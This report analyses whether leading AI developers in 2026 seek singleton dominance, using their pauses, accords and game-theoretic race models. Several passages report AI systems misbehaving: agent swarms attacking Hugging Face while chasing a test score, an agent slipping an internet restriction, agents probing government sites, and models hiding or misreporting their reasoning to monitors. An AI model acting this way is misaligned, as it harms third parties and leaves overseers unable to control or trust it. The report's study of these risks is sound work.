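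In June Anthropic explained why it would not pause alone. It said that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", as quoted by Quartz. It wanted several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The same month, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, but kept its goal of having AI do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Both companies were offering to slow down if their rivals did too. A company that fears losing customers or being at a rival's mercy would be expected to make that offer, but a leader that wanted to dominate could also make it, because it would keep its lead.

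Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, turned this position into a plan. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to do well in a test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

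- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Evaluators reduce a company's privacy, but they needn't slow it down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", so his plan protected what those seeking profit or security would most want to keep.

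Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under Musk's version, companies would give up sales but could keep racing in private, so one that sought dominance would have little trouble accepting it. ETV Bharat reported three days after the essay that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company that is behind has a commercial reason to dislike a rule that would keep it there, so his answer doesn't suggest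 any unusual ambition.

The same reasoning makes the leader's enthusiasm suspect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. It had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to sell shares. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Yet Altman and Musk endorsed the idea, even though their companies had more to lose if a slowdown kept everyone in their current positions. Perhaps they were frightened too, or perhaps they didn't expect the slowdown to happen and so had nothing to lose by agreeing.

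### Stopping after accidents

OpenAI gave up more in practice than it promised to. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks. On 18 August it announced the pause, which covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks.

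The second stop at OpenAI was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI ended that run and said it would also stop other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. At the end of the month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was allowed to do in internal tests.

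Self-interest is enough reason for a company to stop a model that attacks other companies. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the civil and criminal liabilities would be "incredible" if AI models caused damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. A would-be ruler would also stop such a model, because one that ignores its instructions is no use for ruling. Stopping after an accident is therefore weak evidence about motive, though it suggests that none of these companies wants to win regardless of the consequences.

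The ban on tools is somewhat more informative. A model that can't run programs or search for information is a much less useful research assistant, so OpenAI gave up some research speed as well as future sales. A company that cared only about reaching superintelligence first would have kept its agents working and disappointed its customers instead.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much business because of the pauses. Its annualised revenue rose 70% in the third quarter, which included both pauses (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). Brockman credited a doubling of sales to businesses, the result of investments OpenAI had made over time. Revenue might have grown faster without the pauses, but OpenAI still had plenty to sell, including GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September.

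### Agreements that limit nobody's speed

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force and doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed it because it calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The companies gave up little by signing, so they could have done it for almost any reason, including the hope of avoiding stricter rules.

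The dialogue between the United States and China required even less of the two governments. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced further talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Neither government gave up any computing power or promised to train its models more slowly. The channel might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. That would be valuable to governments that wanted only security, but also to one that wanted to dominate, because it too would prefer not to start a war by mistake.

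Amodei supports the talks but wants to keep the restrictions on selling chips to China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants stronger protection against the theft and copying of models. The chip restrictions also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so they fit a commercial motive. But Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic has also turned away customers under Chinese control. A company that cared only about profit would have taken their money unless it feared they would copy its models, so this decision fits a security motive better.

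### Models that stayed inside

Customers could not buy some of the strongest models of 2026. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos for four months, from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches.

By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some insiders wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. The most advanced models sometimes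 hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them, and researchers had not found a technical solution.

Withholding such a model gives up revenue. A developer may do it out of caution or fear of lawsuits, but it may also increase the developer's lead. Suppose a model makes research 25% faster and its developer uses it only internally for four months. The developer makes five months' progress, while rivals with equally good researchers make four. The rivals also can't train their own models on the withheld model's answers. Amodei's estimate of what Anthropic lost concerns the lead that customers could see. The company's lead inside the laboratory may have shrunk by less or even grown.

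Both companies certainly used their unreleased models. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that one of OpenAI's helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. A laboratory can use proofs to advertise its strength without letting anyone else use the model.

Keeping a model inside the company doesn't necessarily protect outsiders either, since unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A permanent policy of internal use would also concentrate power. Some people want the companies to keep frontier intelligence to themselves and let outsiders use it only through finished products. A company that did this purely out of caution might still end up with abilities that no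 customer, rival or government could match.

A developer that withholds a model to avoid danger should also be willing to limit its own use of the model, especially for building the next one. Anthropic has begun to do this on a small scale. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security research may continue. If the new model would make capability research 50% faster, Anthropic loses about a week of progress by waiting.

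A developer with a singleton ambition would dislike this rule more than a delayed release, because it slows the part of the work that produces the lead. But the rule is an experiment, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't tell whether the company follows it. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days, which at the same rate would set each one back by 30 to 45 days of progress. He is asking everyone for a much larger sacrifice than Anthropic has so far made alone.

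### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted better security and alignment, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

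This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company giving up part of its lead without an accident forcing it to. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, it gave up almost half of its lead. Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

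Anthropic may have given up less than six weeks of progress, however. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the delay. Anthropic had also released new versions of two models on 9 November, so it had new products to sell. Some of the work during the delay also protects the company's own property. It is training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal, and it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Investors would want this work done anyway, as would someone who meant to keep the most powerful AI for himself.

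Tech Trenches doubts that the announcement was much of a concession. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when training begins. Anthropic had already told investors in its share offering papers on 26 October that it would delay a new model by more than a month to guard against theft, and it listed the delay as a business risk. But the delay was probably real, since a false statement to investors could bring a lawsuit. Anthropic also warned in the papers that safety measures might slow it down compared with competitors, so the founders knew what they were risking before the listing.

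Shareholders did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is hard to interpret. Safety can also help with hiring. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If caution attracts the best researchers, a purely commercial company might adopt some for that reason.

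### Shares and secrets

OpenAI's postponement of its share offering has been explained by both valuation and safety. The company filed confidentially in June. At the end of that month, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman might wait until 2027 to get a valuation of $1 trillion. In September Altman told Fortune that it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, calls this the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026. A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone.

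Both explanations may be true, but the delay was under discussion well before the September alarm. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, finds the safety fears valid but wonders whether executives find it easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns. By waiting, OpenAI gives up some money and leaves its investors, who have put in more than $180 billion, without an easy way to sell. It also avoids having public shareholders who might object to a pause, or to anything else its leaders want to do. Caution, a wish for a better price and a wish for control could each explain the postponement, so it is weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

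In November OpenAI gave away information about its progress, which is normally valuable in a race. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce major mathematical results about 0.76. Pachocki expected further surprises at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better.

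Pachocki wrote that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that OpenAI gave up a real advantage. A company determined to win would normally keep such figures secret, so the disclosure is some evidence that OpenAI is not seeking dominance. It may not make the race safer, though, because Armstrong and colleagues found that teams often take fewer precautions when they know how close their rivals are.

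Even a sincere proposal for a common limit can affect who is ahead. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noticed that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece. Suppose two equally good models each build up a total error of 120 on the same passage. The one that splits it into 150 pieces scores 0.80 per piece, and the one that splits it into 170 scores about 0.71. A simple limit of 0.75 would stop only the second company. Pachocki acknowledged that comparing laboratories is difficult and suggested using other measurements as well, so there is no reason to suspect a trick. But companies that care about relative gains will argue over such details, just as states argue over which missiles to count.

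### Whether a leader spends its lead

Defenders of racing, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, often say that a leader can use part of its lead to work on safety. Anthropic's policy since February relies on a similar idea, because the company considers whether it has a significant lead before it pauses. If this is right, a cautious developer has good reason to want to be first, and its wish to lead is not evidence of a singleton ambition.

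The lengths of the leads and delays in 2026 allow a rough test.

| | Length |
|---|---|
| Extra time that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk | One to two years |
| American lead over Chinese models, by his account | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Lead of one American company over another, by his account | Rarely more than a few months |
| Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos | Four months |
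| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | At least six weeks |
| OpenAI's pause in August | Two weeks |

The leading developers gave up some time. Anthropic's two delays are evidence for the claim, and neither followed an accident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. But no developer kept waiting until a rival had clearly overtaken it, and the Mythos delay held up sales more than research. OpenAI, which Karpf thought was losing to Anthropic, also paused. Accidents therefore seem to explain the summer's pauses better than the size of a developer's lead does.

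The leads are also too short for the purpose. An American company that was three months ahead and used up its whole lead would gain at most a quarter of the time Amodei wants. Even if every American company stopped until China caught up, they would gain a year at best. AI development is also speeding up, which makes the problem worse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If its rivals have sped up as much, they can close the same gap in capability in half the time.

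Pushing for a lead can also use up the time the lead was meant to provide. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose a laboratory that is level with its rivals pushes for a three-month lead, and the push makes its rivals finish four months sooner. Even if the laboratory then spends the entire lead on safety, it finishes when they do, four months earlier than if it had never pushed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related objection to Amodei's "race to the top", in which a responsible company sets an example that others copy. He thinks Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence to set that example, and that others copy the racing too.

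Amodei answers that the example works better when the leading company sets it, though he concedes that a trailing company's example has some effect. He considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. These reasons explain why he wants democracies to stay ahead of China, but they are weaker reasons for Anthropic to stay ahead of OpenAI or Google, unless it is much more careful than they are.

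Altman and Brockman published a statement a few hours after Amodei's second essay, according to UA.News. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. A developer that wanted to rule through superintelligence would find such limits much harder to accept than a few weeks' delay, because it could never make up the loss later. But so far the limits are only a proposal, and a company gives up nothing by agreeing with them until it has a model that would exceed them.

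## What would change if the ambition were abandoned

Suppose the head of a leading AI company stops wanting to control the first superintelligence, but still wants to sell AI and still distrusts hostile states. The company would still have customers, investors and rivals, so it would go on building AI. The wider effect would depend on whether other developers and governments also gave up the aim, and whether anyone could tell if they had.

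### One developer stops trying to dominate

Gan calculated what happens when one of three racing laboratories cuts its capability research and the other two respond as they like. The last column shows the risk if a common rule imposed the same cut on all three. The finishing times are this report's own calculations using Gan's formula.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Rivals finish after | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three make the cut |
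|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20 months | 57% | 6% |

One laboratory's restraint reduces the risk by only 27% to 30% as much as the common rule would. Even if it almost stops, its rivals finish only two months later than they otherwise would. The risk falls largely because Gan attributes a third of the industry's danger to each laboratory, so a laboratory that slows down removes part of its own third. If only the most reckless developer mattered, as in Polborn's model, one laboratory's restraint would not reduce the risk unless the others followed.

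A laboratory that gave up only its wish to rule would still want the commercial prize. Suppose power makes up half of the prize for each laboratory, and one laboratory stops caring about power. In Gan's model, that laboratory would cut its research share to about 10% and finish almost ten months after its rivals, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 68% (own arithmetic). The laboratory would cut its share so much because falling behind makes it less likely to win, which gives it even less reason to hurry.

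When one laboratory slows down, its rivals may even speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be cautious. But each month of head start also becomes more valuable, because fewer serious competitors remain. Gan finds that when *N* laboratories are level and one slows slightly, the others also slow if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value of a laboratory's existing business, and speed up if the prize is smaller. With three laboratories the threshold is three times, which is the prize in Gan's baseline, so the rivals do not react to a small cut. With four it is eight times. Rivals that want only a modest commercial prize may therefore speed up when one laboratory holds back, while rivals that hope to rule become more careful.

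Gan's model assumes that each laboratory's supply of chips does not depend on what the others do. In practice, a laboratory that did less research might release chips and engineers that its rivals would want. Total spending would then hardly fall, and the industry might slow even less than the table suggests. The laboratory's own behaviour would change more. It could spend longer on safety and could let a rival overtake it in return for a generous payment that a laboratory with singleton ambitions would refuse.

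### Someone else takes the job

A leader who slows down may be replaced. Investors could demand someone who would move faster, and employees whose shares were losing value might agree. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. A board that removed a leader for going too slowly would probably meet less resistance.

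Anthropic's founders have enough votes to resist their shareholders. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the company and could protect a cautious leader. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Most of the people who would have to defend a costly slowdown therefore also have obligations to investors.

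Rivals can also take on work that a company refuses. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for the military. The administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). Some users left ChatGPT for Anthropic's Claude in protest, but Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier AI from the military.

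If there were a 70% chance that someone with the same ambition would replace the leader, the seven-point fall in risk would shrink to about two points on average. But investors profit from sales, not from a founder's rule, so they would more likely choose someone who raced for money. The successor might still have singleton ambitions, because people who want to control superintelligence have the most reason to seek the job.

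### When nobody can see the change

Even if every developer gave up the ambition, they might all continue to race. In the earlier example of the security dilemma, two companies that want only to be safe both race if each thinks there is a 25% chance that the other is greedy, and hold back only if that chance is below 20%. Giving up the ambition doesn't lower that estimate if neither company can see that the other has done so.

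A public promise would barely help, since would-be rulers would make it almost as readily as anyone else. An act can help even if it isn't conclusive. If would-be rulers are half as likely as others to perform it, it lowers the suspicion to 14%, which is enough for each company to hold back, provided each also knows that it has reassured the other.

OpenAI came close to publicly renouncing the ambition on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they wanted many companies to succeed, not "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", as quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They also cited OpenAI's September pause as a costly choice, made without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text, but they come from its internal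 code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Suppose power had been half of the prize, and the three laboratories could convince one another that they had stopped seeking it. Interpolating between Gan's cases suggests that they would finish in about 25 months instead of 18, and that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 59% (own arithmetic). They might also eventually spend less, as investors stopped paying for the chance of a single winner. They would still compete for customers, but a leader would have less reason to refuse a common rule.

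### A promise to help the winner

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (as preserved by the policy archive AGORA). OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A would-be ruler could not keep this promise, but a developer that did would remove itself as a competitor, which makes the race much safer in Gan's baseline.

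But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help. The trigger, even odds of success within two years, also suits a race with one clear leader better than the race of 2026, in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Several of them could meet it at about the same time, and each could say that the others should assist it. In September, Brockman said he personally thinks "we're there" on AGI, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. If he is right, OpenAI has no reason to stop competing and assist a rival.

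*Our principles* (Altman, 26 April 2026) does not mention the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further, but a company can collaborate with its rivals and still keep racing them. He also expects the principles to change, and commits only to being transparent about when, how and why. He doesn't expressly withdraw the charter, which still stood in September according to Tech Trenches, but a rival could hardly rely on a promise that OpenAI no longer repeats.

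The omission is weak evidence that OpenAI wants to dominate, because investors who have paid for a share of its profits would not want it to start working for Anthropic. The principles oppose concentrated power. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) suggests this could be a reaction to political pressure and the prospect of regulation.

The day after Altman published the principles, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped another arrangement that depended on AGI. Willison recounts that for years their contract had said Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI would also have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft then, but it will now share revenue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Because the old terms increased what OpenAI stood to gain from AGI by limiting Microsoft's share, ending them gives OpenAI slightly less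 reason to hurry.

### A promise to share the winnings

Developers could also agree in advance that whoever wins will give away much of the profit. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such a windfall clause in 2020. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added it to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take fewer precautions the more its closest rival minds losing. They write the share of the prize that the winner gives away as *τ*. They also measure how much developers dislike the chosen causes, from 0 if a donation is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. If *d* is this dislike, the clause reduces enmity from *e* to

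*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*)

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2. The leader's expected payoff is its chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by what the prize is still worth to it after the donation (own arithmetic):

| Share of the prize pledged | Enmity under the clause | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 28% | 0.65 |
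| 65% | 0.2 | 0% | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

The leader more than doubles its expected payoff by pledging 65%, because it no longer has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Pledging more gives away more money without making anyone safer.

The clause has this effect only if every competitor joins, so Bova and colleagues suggest that it should come into force only once all have signed. The developers also need to think reasonably well of the causes. A leader that knows its position gains from a suitable clause if *d* is below 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is its chance of avoiding disaster without one. In the example, that limit is 0.71. A leader so far ahead that it would take every precaution anyway gains nothing by signing. Developers are generally more willing to join when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from safety.

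A windfall clause would do less about a singleton ambition than about a profit motive. Bova and colleagues assume a prize that the winner can divide, and note that it could be economic power instead of profit. But a ruler could give his profits to charity and keep his power. If the clause made him share power, he might consider that nearly as bad as a disaster, and when *d* is 1 the formula leaves enmity unchanged. The winner might also be strong enough to obstruct the courts, a difficulty that O'Keefe and colleagues recognised. A would-be ruler could sign the clause expecting to break it, so his signature would not reassure rivals much.

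### Giving up control or secrecy

Outside control over how a company uses its AI addresses the ambition more directly. Evaluators inside a company can report what they see, but they may not be able to stop anything. Amodei wants the law to let the government block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A developer that accepted such a veto while it was still too weak to ignore one would give its rivals better evidence that it had abandoned the ambition than a speech would.

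The people with outside control could become the danger. The military dispute of February 2026 began because the government wanted to use Anthropic's AI without the company's restrictions. A power to refuse is safer than a power to give orders, especially if several independent bodies share the power to refuse, because no single body could then use the AI to rule.

Publishing research would leave much less to control. In Gan's model, if every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings on making AI more capable, none can get ahead. Each laboratory's research also speeds up all the others and adds to the danger they share, so none has reason to go faster than the industry as a whole would choose. Average research falls to 0.06% of computing, the same as under the common rule. If the laboratories kept their findings private but the prize went to one chosen at random, research would fall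 only to 0.33%. Publishing how much a laboratory spends on safety would not have this effect, because it would not help rivals catch up.

In practice, publication would be slower and less complete. A laboratory that published everything six months late could stay six months ahead, which in Gan's baseline raises its chance of winning from 33% to 44% (own arithmetic). Any research it kept private would also restart the contest. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. An American laboratory that published to show its domestic competitors it did not want to dominate them might also help a Chinese laboratory catch up.

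A company that published its best ideas immediately would give up its lead, which would be strong evidence against a singleton ambition. Refusing to publish is not evidence for one, because an ordinary company also wants to keep its best ideas from competitors.

### Governments give it up too

Companies can't easily create a common rule by themselves. In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to go slowly doesn't last because each laboratory gains by breaking it. Gan also notes that competition law might restrict agreements between companies, though it can treat safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output. Amodei says only legislation can secure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In his view, one company that breaks its promise is enough to put the public at risk.

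Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation has largely stalled, although Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027. They may still meet resistance from the White House. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Such a ban would apply to American companies whatever their motives, but it could not stop a foreign government.

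Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. If governments also gave up trying to dominate, and could check on one another, this objection would be much weaker. Publication would be less risky too. Private spending might continue, since Gan's common rule lets laboratories buy chips and use them to serve customers. But development could slow considerably, as it does under that rule in Gan's model.

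Safety research would also reduce risk more. If three racing laboratories raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing, they would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 54% in that case, and at 4% if the laboratories did the same amount of safety research under a common rule.

Governments would still need to detect cheating, because a secret project would gain a lead if everyone else obeyed. Two of the outcomes that Altman described to his staff in October would address this. One, which he reportedly prefers, is an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The other is a single international consortium in which the main laboratories would pool their research and supply models to the member countries, as The News International reports. A body able to stop any dangerous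 project in the world would have one of the powers of Bostrom's singleton. Governments that had given up trying to dominate would therefore have to create a limited form of that supremacy, share it, and prevent any one of them from taking it over.

### Whether rules or motives matter more

On one view, commerce alone would keep the race going, so rules on speed matter more than anyone's motives. Gan's figures support this. If power is half the prize and every laboratory stops seeking it, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 59%, while a common rule that allows only a year of delay cuts it to 47%. Inspectors can also measure computing more easily than ambition. A rule still works if one would-be ruler remains, as long as it binds him before he is strong enough to ignore it.

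People who think commercial and military incentives explain AI racing without singleton ambitions should give up that view if a leading developer refused a verifiable common rule that kept its rank, saved it money and bound its foreign rivals, because neither profit nor security would explain the refusal. They should also reconsider if a company's new leader lacked the ambition and sharply cut its research while its customers, chips and rivals stayed the same.

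On the other view, the ambition matters most at the end, when a developer has to decide whether to stop, share what it has built or use it to shut everyone else down. The ambition could decide what happens in those last months even if it had little effect on spending in the ten years before. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger in an 18-month, full-speed takeoff comes in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only about three months. The model also stops counting danger once AI surpasses human scientists, so it would count the outcome as a success even if a founder then used an obedient superintelligence to rule the world.

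This view would be wrong if leaders without the ambition behaved just as badly at the end of the race. For example, a company that had accepted outside control and promised away most of its winnings might still build its next model for fear of losing customers, even after independent evaluators said it was too dangerous to build. Giving up the ambition would then have made little difference. The view would also be wrong if someone known to want supremacy stopped or shared when they could have won, or if several developers got through the takeoff together and none could exclude the others.

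Much of this evidence would come too late to be useful. A better test is to ask developers now, while courts can still enforce the agreement, to accept a binding veto held by someone else, and to pay them for any sales they lose. A company that wanted only money should accept if the payment were large enough. A company that refused any amount might want to dominate, but it might also distrust whoever held the veto, so the offer would have to let the company help choose the veto holder.
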